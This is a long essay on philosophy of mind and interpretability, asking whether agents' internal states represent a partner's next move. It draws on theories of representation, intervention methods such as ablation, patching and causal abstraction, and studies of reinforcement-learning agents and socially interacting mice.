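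William Ramsey makes this charge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argues that a state must fit a certain "job description" to be a representation. As Gładziejewski and Miłkowski report, he holds that detectors are only causal mediators, which pass an effect along, and that calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. The memory unit in the agent that just repeats its moves is an example. A's last move sets the unit, and the unit sets A's next move. This explanation is complete without anything being about B.

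Shea replies that content has explanatory value when an agent reaches the same distant outcome by different routes, because a description of each sensory input and each movement would leave out what the routes have in common. This reply is strong for an agent that uses different cues to match many kinds of partner, but Ramsey seems to have the better case when the agent has one fixed habit.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski respond to the charge by asking for more than detection. They hold that an internal model represents its target through structural similarity, as a map does, when relations among its parts mirror relations among parts of the target. Similarity alone is too common to be enough. It has to be a cause of success, so that making the model more similar to its target would make the agent more successful, at least up to a point. (Too much detail can make a model slow to use or bad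 at predicting new cases.)

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat hippocampus, where neurons called place cells respond to particular locations. Cells for nearby locations tend to be active together, so relations among the cells mirror distances in a maze. When a rat plans a route, the cells can fire in sequence before it moves. If an experimenter scrambled the relations among the cells, the rat should get worse at finding food. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that the cells alone determine what the rat does, but they argue that its success also depends on how well the relations among the cells match the maze. If the maze changed to match the scrambled relations, the rat could do as well as before.

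Suppose the partner, B, cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order, and A has one unit for each move. The rock unit activates the paper unit, which activates the scissors unit, which activates the rock unit again. These connections mirror B's cycle, so A can run through them before B moves to predict what B will play in two or three rounds. Reversing the connections would make A lose to this partner but win against one that cycled the other way. A's success depends on the match between its connections and B's habits.

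The memory unit fails this test. It is high after left and low after right, but A would work just as well if these values were swapped, provided that the part of A that reads the unit changed too. No relation among the unit's states has to mirror a relation among B's moves. The same is true of a forecast unit considered alone. It can be about B's next move only as part of a larger model, just as a dot can stand for a town only on a map. To defend a structural claim, a researcher would therefore need to show how the forecast arises, not just find a unit that holds it.

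Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require a representation to be somewhat independent of its target. They compare someone who walks across a city by reacting to familiar landmarks with someone who follows satellite navigation. The first person's turns depend on the surroundings, while the second person's depend on what is stored in the device. An internal model can similarly run without its target. This makes it well suited to representing the future, because a state can't react to an action that hasn't happened yet.

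Morgan, another philosopher, objects that detectors have structural similarity too. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the temperature rises, so the order of its shapes mirrors the order of temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat does not need this order. If the strip took an odd shape at 33 °C, the thermostat would still work, as long as that shape switched the heating correctly.

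Coupled systems are harder to classify. The follower's similarity to its partner seems to contribute to its success. But the partner drives the follower from moment to moment, so the follower mostly lacks the independence of a model that can run alone. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow for mixed systems in which the senses correct an internal model, but do not say exactly how much independence is enough.

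### Explaining A without content

Some philosophers doubt that choosing the right content matters for explaining how an agent works. Frances Egan argues that content is a gloss, which is useful for presenting a theory but is not part of it. As Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, content would belong to the theory only if scientists used it to identify states, and if a natural relation, rather than the scientists' interests, determined it. Egan thinks neither condition holds, because scientists identify states by the mathematical functions the states compute, and choose a state's content from the many things that correlate with it according to what they want to explain to their readers.

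A neuroscientist who studies face recognition, for example, will say that a neuron represents a face, not two dots above a curved line, even if it responds to both. Similarly, someone who studies social behaviour has a reason to say "the partner's choice" where someone who studies memory would say "the previous choice". Egan's complete explanation of the copying game would state what each unit computes, how the units affect each other and how they correlate with the moves, and would explain every point that A wins or loses. Replacing the partner with a slot machine would change the content that many theories assign to the memory unit, but not what the unit computes.

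Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that some research meets them. He thinks that in Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition, the system's own abilities to encode and decode faces restrict what its states can represent. On his reading of Egan, a difference in content matters only if it makes a difference to what the system does or how it does it. The difference between "I went left" and "B will go left" passes this test when partners vary, because a unit that represents "B will go left" should change when a reverser replaces a copier, while a unit that represents "I went left" should stay the same. The choice between those two contents is therefore not just a matter of presentation. The choice between "B will go left" and "left will pay" may be, if A has only ever played to match.

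Egan has also criticised Shea's theory. According to his replies to reviewers, she objects that it contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves content with nothing to explain. The theory is meant to avoid the first problem by basing content on the causes of an agent's success, which do not depend on what researchers find interesting. But someone still has to say which outcome counts as A's success, and in a game with a partner, "matching B" and "earning points" are both reasonable answers.

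Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, proposes asking what representational talk does for science instead of how to define representation. He argues that it lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Someone who found a computer on a beach might describe its circuits as adding numbers, and so form hypotheses about how its parts affect each other. Historians similarly describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, in terms of the moon's motion. The description can be useful whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

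Chirimuuta takes a related view in *Evaluating Neural Representations*. A neuron's firing has countless causes, from the cells that feed into it to the object the animal is looking at. Saying that the neuron represents the object lets researchers focus on the cause that matters for behaviour and leave out the steps in between. But a partner's future action does not cause the firing, so there is no such chain of causes to shorten. Researchers who call the firing a representation would instead have to be picking out something that it helps the animal prepare for.

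Richmond's proposal fits much of what neuroscientists do, and it avoids arguments about definitions that may never end. But describing a unit as a forecast still implies that the unit will change with B's rule and that A's plan will depend on it. If the unit only stores A's last move, both implications are false and the description is a bad model of A. Richmond's proposal therefore requires the same experiments, even though it sets aside the question of what representation is.

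Enactive and dynamical theorists go further and try to explain behaviour by how agents interact with their surroundings, without appealing to content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that detectors have any content, and Stepp and Turvey explain some anticipation by how two systems are connected. On such accounts, two people carrying a table stay coordinated because each person's push changes the other's next step. The agent that repeats its moves against a copier fits this description well, because neither agent has to predict the other.

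In a comment on the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini replies that even if simple robots manage without representations, this shows little about the central cases of cognition. Baker and colleagues mention abilities that some philosophers call representation-hungry because they involve things that are distant, abstract or nonexistent. For example, when a rat's place cells run through a route the rat has never taken, nothing in its surroundings could guide the sequence step by step.

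Predicting a partner's next action doesn't necessarily require representing it, even though that action doesn't exist yet either. In the coupled systems, a follower can run ahead of its partner just by reacting to it. The case for representation is stronger when contact is missing, as when A has to choose before seeing any of B's current move and has to combine what it knows about B with a goal it has not had before. A habit formed through earlier interaction could still explain the choice if A had practised the same combination often enough.

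The table shows what each position implies if A has played only copying partners. The memory and plan units belong to an agent that simply repeats its moves. The forecast unit belongs to an agent that works out B's move and then chooses its own. Several entries extend a theory to a case its author did not discuss.

| Position | Memory unit | Plan unit | Forecast unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (information) | B's next move, among many other things | B's next move, among many other things | B's next move, among many other things |
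| Dretske | B's next move, if learning gave it that function | Nothing about B, since its function is to produce a move | B's next move |
| Millikan | B's next move | An instruction to go left or right, and perhaps also B's next move | B's next move |
| Neander | A's last move | An instruction to go left or right | Something A can already detect |
| Shea | B's next move, if matching B is a task function | An instruction to go left or right | B's next move |
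| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Nothing about B | Nothing about B | B's next move, if the unit is part of a model of B |
| Ramsey | Nothing, because it only relays a cause | Nothing about B | B's next move, if the unit does more than relay a cause |
| Egan | Whatever content suits the presentation | Whatever content suits the presentation | Whatever content suits the presentation |
| Richmond | "A's last move" is the more useful description | "A's plan" is the more useful description | "B's next move" is the more useful description |
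| Enactive and dynamical accounts | No content, because the interaction explains the matching | No content, because the interaction explains the matching | No content, if the interaction can explain the matching here too |

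## Testing by intervention whether the state is used as a forecast

Most theories that require a representation to do more than carry information also require it to affect what the agent does. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality, meaning that later processes that need information about a feature get it from r. In their example of someone judging whether an apple is ripe, activity might spill over from the neurons that guide the decision into an area that plays no part in it. Activity in that area would carry information about ripeness and predict whether the person eats the apple, but the person would make the same choice without that activity.

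A claim that A uses r is therefore a claim about what A would do if r were different. The most direct test is to change r while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Pohl and colleagues describe such experiments on area MT, where neurons respond most strongly to motion in particular directions. Stimulating neurons that respond most to one direction shifted monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction. Damage to MT specifically impaired motion perception. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area instead changed how quickly the animals reported a direction, which suggests that activity there relates to the strength of the evidence.

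The MT result is especially informative because the researchers could predict which way the reports would shift. Stimulation during the monkeys' prisoner's dilemma made them cooperate less, but nobody could set the neurons to "the other monkey will defect" and see whether the recorded monkey acted accordingly. In an artificial network, researchers can overwrite any unit and run the same episode with and without the change.

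### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding wrote these criteria for language models, but they apply equally well to an agent with a partner.

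A successful probe meets the first criterion. To test for use, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the network does worse. Choosing what to remove is hard because the researcher doesn't know how the rest of the network extracts the information from the activity. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network. The removal should make the outputs of every plausible successful probe for the property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

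The network also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the researcher removes information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, it may well do worse at the task, but this isn't evidence that it was using the information about number.

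To test for misrepresentation, a researcher has to write a value into the network's activity. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activity until the probes classify the word as a noun, then checks whether BERT rates the sentence as more acceptable. If it does, the original activity misrepresented the word. The researcher can also write a false value into a case that the network handles correctly and check whether the network behaves as if the value were true.

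In the copying game, a probe for B's next move can use the memory unit, the plan unit or the forecast unit, so removing everything such a probe could use would remove all three. Harding accepts that when a researcher cannot change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which one the activity represents. One remedy is to intervene only on cases in which the properties diverge. For A, those are games that include reversing partners, or games in which A earns points for differing from B.

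### Ablating, patching and steering

Researchers usually change a network's state in one of three ways. Let v be a unit vector in activation space, so that v·r is the amount of the activity r along v.

| Intervention | New state | What it supports if A's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the direction | r − (v·r)v | A's behaviour depends on its activity along v |
| Patching from episode 2 into episode 1 | r₁ + (v·r₂ − v·r₁)v | Replacing the activity along v is enough to change A's behaviour in episode 1 |
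| Steering with strength α | r + αv | A push of this size along v can change A's behaviour |

Ablating a single probe's direction often leaves the information intact elsewhere. Iterative null space projection addresses this by fitting a linear probe, removing the direction it reads, and repeating this on what remains until linear probes can no longer recover the property. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover it, and that the procedure can damage information about other properties whose directions overlap with the removed ones.

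The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's own. Suppose a researcher tries to remove A's memory by freezing the memory unit at high for a whole game against a copier. A then goes left every round, and B usually copies. From the third round on, A still earns a point in 90% of rounds, so the unit looks useless. If the researcher instead sets the unit by a coin toss before each round, A's score falls to 50%. The frozen unit carries no information, but the rest of A can still act on its value.

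An ablation can also fail to harm play because another part of the network takes over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists redundant pathways as a reason why researchers rarely find a small set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Since almost any damage may lower a score, it recommends comparing an ablation with the removal of random components of the same size and measuring the effect on other behaviours. If ablating the supposed forecast harms A's play just as much in a game without a partner, the damage was probably too general to support a claim about B.

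*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activity during that run, then substitutes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. For A, the researcher could take activity from a round in which A should expect "left" and patch it into a round in which A should expect "right". Harding objects that the activity from the first round may not contain the value the researcher thinks it does. If A had misread its partner's badge in that round, the patch would insert the wrong forecast.

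In steering, the researcher usually sets the direction v to the average difference in activity between two kinds of episode, then chooses how strongly to apply it. This can be useful even if nobody knows how it works. But steering along a direction that a probe reads accurately may have little effect, because the network may not use that direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a case where a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

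Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. A probe supports an association, such as "B's next move is decodable from A's activity". An intervention supports a claim such as "changing this activity changes A's choice in the conditions tested". A counterfactual claim is about a particular round, such as "A would have gone right if this unit had been low". It requires knowing how that same round would have gone with the unit changed, and it doesn't extend to other rounds without a model of how the network works. They complain that researchers often have evidence for one kind of claim but state a stronger one.

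### Paying A to match and to mismatch

Even if an intervention clearly shows that A uses the unit, it doesn't show that A uses it as a forecast. An example is the agent that remembers its last move, forecasts that B will copy it and then plans to match B. Replacing the value of any one of the three units with a coin toss lowers A's score from 90% to 50%, because the plan depends on the forecast and the forecast depends on the memory.

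The test for misrepresentation doesn't distinguish the memory, forecast and plan units either. In a round where B is about to break its habit, the researcher can set the memory unit to the side B will choose. A then forecasts that side, plans to go there and earns a point. Setting the forecast or plan unit to that side also earns A a point. All three units would therefore appear to have misrepresented B's choice, although the memory unit had correctly stored A's last move.

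Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, makes a similar argument about vision. Activity in the visual system may predict an object's mass and help a person judge how heavy it is without representing mass. It may instead represent a rocky texture, from which the person infers that the object is heavy. Brooke-Wilson also warns of the opposite error, because the brain may represent something that never reaches the process that produces the answer. Similarly, A might forecast B's move but decide to ignore the forecast, so that it has no effect on the game.

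A sharper test is to write a forecast of B's action into A, both in games where A earns points for matching B and in games where it earns them for mismatching. Pohl and colleagues note that the brain may combine sensory representations with representations of goals to form plans, so the same forecast should lead A to different choices in the two kinds of game.

Suppose that A has learned both games, plays against both copiers and reversers, and can tell from cues which game and which partner it has. Just before A chooses, the researcher sets one unit to its value for "left". For the memory unit, this means "I went left last round". A should then choose as follows:

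| Unit set to "left" | Copier, match | Copier, mismatch | Reverser, match | Reverser, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory unit | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Forecast unit | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Plan unit | Left | Left | Left | Left |

Changing the payoff separates the forecast unit from the plan unit, but the researcher also needs the reversers to separate it from the memory unit. If A remembers going left against a reverser, it should expect B to go right, whereas a forecast of "left" means A expects B to go left, whoever the partner is.

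The test measures A's choice in the same round, not its score, so B's actual move doesn't matter and the researcher doesn't have to wait for a round in which A is wrong. It is also worth setting the unit to "right", which should reverse every entry in the table. An intervention that merely disrupted A, or gave it a general preference for one side, would not produce this pattern.

The test requires A to have learned the mismatching game beforehand. An agent that has only played the matching game may forecast B's action but be unable to use the forecast to avoid B. It would then go left in both games, just as it would if the unit represented its own plan. So a negative result is informative only if A can play both games well without intervention.

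A positive result is also open to interpretation, because it shows only that A treats the unit as indicating the side A has to match or avoid. If a slot machine determined the winning side, a unit that predicted the machine's next result would pass the same test. It helps to look, as Brooke-Wilson proposes, for the other states and predictions that should accompany a representation. For instance, after the researcher writes in "B will go left", A should be more surprised if B goes right, and A's estimate of its own reward should change with the side it chooses.

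By the same logic, some interventions should leave behaviour unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes causal scrubbing, in which the researcher swaps activity between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. A should forecast "left" both against a copier after going left and against a reverser after going right, so swapping the forecast unit's activity between those two rounds should leave A's choice unchanged. Swapping the memory unit's activity instead should make A choose the other side.

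### Scoring a whole algorithm

Researchers can extend these tests from one unit to a complete account of how A works. In causal abstraction, they write a simple algorithm, such as "remember the last move, identify the partner, forecast its move, then choose according to the payoff", and match each step to part of the network's activity. Then they swap one of those parts between two episodes, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

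Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the set of interventions performed. The choice of interventions matters for partners because, if every swap comes from a matching game, an algorithm with a forecast and one with only a plan make the same predictions, and both can score 100%.

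### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An intervention can also give the network a state that it would never reach by itself. Harding warns that the rest of the network may then behave strangely, and that the effect may grow as it passes through more layers. Harding doesn't measure this effect, but a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues shows how it can mislead a researcher.

The network copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. The first and third units equal the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

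Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activity along this direction differs between the runs because the first unit differs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But in ordinary runs the second unit is always 0 and the output comes entirely from the third unit. The patch left the third unit unchanged and altered the output by raising the second unit to 2.

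Ablating the same direction would not expose the mistake. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, so the direction appears to be necessary as well. Ablating the units one at a time gives the right answer, since setting either of the first two to 0 leaves the output unchanged, while setting the third to 0 removes it. This is easy with three units whose roles are known, but the units in real networks rarely have such separate roles.

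Makelov and colleagues report the same phenomenon in language models. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 is given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John handed over some milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributed very little to the task. They argue that such misleading directions should be common. They don't reject patching altogether. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did appear to carry the position, and they confirmed this by studying how other components wrote and read it.

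Wu and colleagues object to calling these results illusions. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by patching only the part of it that can affect the output. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third unit in the tiny network, which does carry the input. Patching the whole unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the connected part changes it to 1.8, so the test wrongly counts the unit as illusory. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching the directions in question produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model solved 91.6% of the original problems. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

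The objection to the test seems right, and an accuracy of 4% is poor evidence that a direction controls the answer. But even if patching reveals facts about distributed representations, as Wu and colleagues prefer to say, that doesn't establish what the network does when nobody intervenes. Patching a direction could make A go left in the matching game and right in the mismatching game even if A's ordinary forecasts used a different pathway. The researcher also has to show that activity along this direction carries A's forecast in ordinary rounds, and that the parts of A that choose its move normally depend on that activity.

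### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

A more general problem with causal abstraction is that the researcher has to decide how to match the algorithm's steps to the network's activity. Most work assumes that this match is linear, so that each step corresponds to a direction or a set of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without that restriction. It reports that non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in networks with random, untrained weights.

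A flexible map, like a flexible decoder, can combine A's memory unit and badge unit into a "forecast" that A never computes. The map can also translate a change in this forecast back into changes in the two units, so A will respond to the intervention much as the algorithm predicts.

Restricting the map to linear ones avoids this but may miss a forecast that A stores in a more complicated format, which is the dilemma in the title. Because a high score from a flexible map shows very little on its own, a reasonable compromise might be to limit the map before looking at the results and require it to work much better on the trained agent than on an untrained copy. The researcher could also fit the map using some partners and payoffs and test it on combinations it has not seen.

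### When play gets worse but decoding does not

An intervention that damages A's forecast may not make B's action harder to decode, so the decoder may not be a reliable way to check that the intervention damaged the forecast. Hayes (2026) provides evidence for this in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*.

Hayes trained agents to collect resources and avoid threats on a small grid while managing their energy. The agents had no partner, but decoders could predict whether they would later succeed from their early internal activity. In the most predictable agent, the decoder ranked a success above a failure about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hayes then disabled parts of the trained agents, including their memory and some of their sensors.

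Success and decodability both fell in only 13 of the 55 combinations of agent and damage. Removing the signal that an agent had reached a resource lowered the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points, but success and decodability fell together in only one of the five agents. Hayes suggests that a damaged agent can come to fail in a stereotyped way, which makes its future easier to predict. The agents were also trained with all their parts in place, and Hayes acknowledges that removing a part afterwards may have put them into unfamiliar states.

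Something similar can happen with partners. When the researcher freezes A's memory unit at high, A keeps going left and the copier usually does too. A decoder that reads the frozen unit always outputs "left" and is still right about 90% of the time, even though the unit no longer carries any information. Changing A also changes how B behaves, so researchers need to recalculate the chance level after an intervention.

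### How far a result carries

An intervention may work perfectly in the games a researcher used and still fail in others. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test examples, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. They argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence does not distinguish, since a conclusion generalises only as far as all those explanations agree.

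They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal the difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can recover them as separate features. In the basic copying game, A's last move, its plan and its forecast always change together, so the mismatching game and the reversers are used to tell them apart.

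If the forecast unit passes the test with both payoffs and both kinds of partner, the result should carry over to new rounds of those games, because the remaining explanations all predict the same outcome there. Their predictions may differ for a partner that cycles through its moves, or one that A has never met. A might have a general way of predicting partners, or it might have learned one rule for each badge. To find out which, the researcher would have to let A learn about a new kind of partner, then check whether the same unit carries the forecast and whether A still acts on a false value written into it.

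## Partner predictions in agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training adjusts its network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. This process doesn't require the agent to predict its partner. If a decoder can extract information about the partner from the trained network, the agent may have learned that information because it was useful, or the information may be a by-product of something else the agent learned. Researchers can find out which more easily than they can with monkeys, because they can also retrain the agent under other conditions.

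### Where the other agents will end up

In an early study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. They rewarded the agents for having an agent close to each landmark and penalised collisions. Each agent received its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

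After training the agents, the researchers fitted linear decoders to predict which landmark each of the other agents would be covering at the end of the 25-step episode. Decoders using the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Those using the agent's observations or the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those using the network's outputs, which are the agent's accelerations, did no better than chance.

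The researchers conclude that the agents model each other's intentions. The first layer does seem to make the other agents' destinations easier to decode, but geometry may explain this. Agents often end up at a landmark they are already near. A linear decoder cannot calculate distances from coordinates, because that involves squaring them, so it would do better if the first layer had already computed which agents were near which landmarks. Such a layer would represent only where the agents are now.

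The agent's own plan could also explain some of the accuracy. If the three agents end up at different landmarks and A is heading for the first, each of the others must be heading for the second or the third. A decoder that read only A's plan could then be right 50% of the time. That would explain the lowest reported accuracy but not the highest.

The agent could use the information even though it is lost between the first layer and the output. An agent that used a forecast to choose its own landmark would no longer need the forecast once it had chosen, so later layers might keep only the choice. The chance-level result from the outputs is even less informative, because knowing that A is accelerating to the left reveals little about which landmark another agent will reach, however A made its decision. To find out whether the agent uses the information, a researcher would have to change it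 in the first layer and see whether A heads for a different landmark.

Under the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A decoder could predict this agent's landmark almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, so Matiisen and colleagues took their main decoding results from agents whose order was shuffled in every training episode.

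In another test, trained agents worked with two simple partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The third agent completed the task in 78% of episodes when these partners left the third landmark free, but in only 5% when they left the first free and 2% when they left the second free. This agent was clearly relying on a habit, at least with these partners. Agents trained with shuffling were about as successful with the fixed partners as with each other, so they must have responded to something about their partners, though possibly only their positions.

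### A cook that assigns its partner's tasks

The agents in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and make soup. There were two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving, and partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each. One partner might wait two steps when preparing ingredients and ten when serving. The agent had an extra action that set which task its partner worked on. It could not see the partner's speeds directly, but it could store what it had observed in a memory of 128 units.

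In tests with unfamiliar partners, agents trained with many partners earned more reward than agents trained with only one or agents without memory. The partners of these agents also spent more time on whichever task they did faster. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the tasks, and soup production recovered.

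The researchers looked for a partner model inside the network by recording agents' activity with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts. They fitted linear decoders to predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's average activity up to a given step. At the first step, these decoders did no better than ones fitted to random vectors. Accuracy then rose as the agents gained experience with their partners. It was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and lowest for "non-influential" agents, which had also trained with many partners but could not assign tasks to them. The researchers conclude that partner modelling emerges when an agent can influence what its partner does.

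Random vectors are a weak baseline, because a decoder can learn only how common each speed is from them. An untrained network with memory would be a stricter baseline. The researchers also tested the decoders on new episodes with the same combinations of speeds, so the results don't show whether the decoders would work for new combinations.

The agents trained with a single partner are a more useful comparison because they had nothing to gain from telling partners apart. The decoders still recovered more about partners' speeds from these agents than from the non-influential agents, so some of the decodable information seems to come from something other than a learned model of the partner.

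One possible source is the agent's record of its own assignments. Suppose an agent leaves its partner on the current task while soup keeps arriving and switches the task when production slows. The partner will then spend most of its time on the task it is faster at. If it is on that task 80% of the time, and half of all partners are faster at each task, a unit that stores only the current assignment will predict the partner's better task with 80% accuracy. (These figures are made up.)

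This would explain why accuracy rises during an episode and why it is lower in agents that make no assignments. It would also explain why, after the partner changed halfway through an episode, the agent's internal states came to resemble those from episodes spent entirely with the new kind of partner. The agent's assignments had changed in the same way.

An agent that follows this rule must register something that depends on the partner's speed, such as that soup has slowed down, but that is much less information than an estimate of how fast the partner is at each task. To test whether the decoders rely on a record of past assignments, a researcher could fix the sequence of assignments in advance and use it with partners of different speeds. If the decoders still recovered the speeds, a record of assignments could not explain the result. For existing recordings, the researcher could give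 a baseline decoder the past assignments and measure how much adding the agent's internal state improves its predictions.

The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. In this experiment, partners only prepared ingredients and ranged from competent to completely random. With unfamiliar partners, blind agents that had trained with a variety of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. Agents can evidently adapt to a partner they never see, but they may do this by remembering a fact about their own recent past, namely that their last trip to the pot produced no soup.

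The researchers did not alter any hidden state, but they propose transplanting one. They would start an agent with the memory it had at the end of an earlier episode and check whether it adapts faster to the same partner. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports a similar transplant in recurrent agents. Agents that started from a saved state typically converged in about 50 steps instead of about 250, and randomising the most important dimensions of that state removed the advantage.

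Transplanting the memory of a different partner would be a more revealing test of a claim about partners. A researcher could take the state of an agent whose partner was good at serving and insert it into an episode with a partner who is bad at serving. If the agent represents the partner's ability, it should start by assigning the new partner to serve. But it might also do this if it had only stored the earlier assignment and was repeating it. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would have to change what earns points, as with the matching and mismatching games, for instance by rewarding the agent for giving partners practice at their weaker task.

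### Lasting traits and next actions

A partner's speed is a lasting trait, and knowing a trait is different from predicting the next action. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) includes partners defined by five numbers, which are the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after both players cooperated and 0.2 after both defected. These probabilities stay the same throughout the game, but the best forecast of the partner's next move depends on the outcome of the previous round.

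An agent could therefore represent a partner's trait without working out the partner's next action, or predict the next action from a simple memory without representing the trait. The two kinds of state are also wrong at different times. If a partner that is generally slow at serving happens to deliver a soup, A is still right to represent the partner as slow, but is wrong on that step if it represents the partner as about to stand still.

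The decoders in the Overcooked study were used to decode a trait, not the partner's next action. The next action could be decoded from the same agents, but the result would be hard to interpret because the agent controls which task its partner is doing. For example, just after the agent has switched its partner to serving, its own instruction predicts that the partner will soon fetch a bowl.

### Neural dimensions that two mice share

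Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between animals and artificial agents by applying the same analysis to both in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a frontal area that helps to regulate social behaviour, from two mice at once while the mice interacted freely. In some pairs they recorded glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons and make up most of the cortex, and in others GABAergic neurons, which mainly inhibit other neurons.

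To find activity that the two animals had in common, the researchers used partial least squares correlation. Let x(t) be the activity of all the recorded neurons in one mouse at time t, and y(t) the activity in the other, with each neuron scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method finds two weight vectors of length one, u and v, that maximise

cov(u·x(t), v·y(t))

Here u·x(t) is a weighted sum of the activity of the first mouse's neurons, and v·y(t) is the same for the second mouse. If neuron 3 in the first mouse rises and falls with neuron 7 in the second, and no other neurons covary across the two brains, then all of u's weight is on neuron 3 and all of v's weight is on neuron 7.

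The method then looks for further pairs of weight vectors at right angles to the earlier ones. Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance between neuron i in the first mouse and neuron j in the second. The singular value decomposition C = UΔVᵀ gives all the pairs at once. The columns of U and V are the weight vectors, and the diagonal of Δ contains the covariance for each pair.

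The method always finds some covariance, so the researchers repeated it 10,000 times, each time shifting one mouse's recording in time by a random amount relative to the other's. They counted a pair of vectors as a shared dimension only if its covariance and its correlation each exceeded 97.5% of the values from the shifted data. They called activity outside the shared dimensions "unique" to each mouse.

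The shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in the GABAergic neurons' activity, but only about 5% in the glutamatergic neurons'. With a solid divider between the mice, neither type had significant shared dimensions. When a mouse met two different partners, its GABAergic neurons' contributions to the shared dimensions were more similar between the two meetings than expected by chance.

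Zhang and colleagues tested whether the mice shared activity only because they moved together. They tracked 75 features of the animals' posture and movement and separated the part that was correlated between the two mice from the part that was not. The correlated part contained only 9% of the variance in behaviour, and the partner's uncorrelated behaviour independently accounted for some of the shared activity.

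That contribution was fairly small. Behaviour of any kind explained about 28% of the variance in the GABAergic neurons' shared dimensions, and the partner's uncorrelated behaviour accounted for about 20% of that, or roughly 6% of the total variance. Still, the result shows that the neurons carry information about the partner that the mouse's own movements do not explain, which many studies of interacting animals cannot show.

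However, the information is about what the partner is doing now. The method compares the two brains at the same moment, and the correlation between their average activity was highest with no delay. To show that one mouse's brain forecasts the other's behaviour, a study would have to relate its activity to what the other mouse did afterwards, while controlling for what that mouse was already doing.

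### Chasers and explorers

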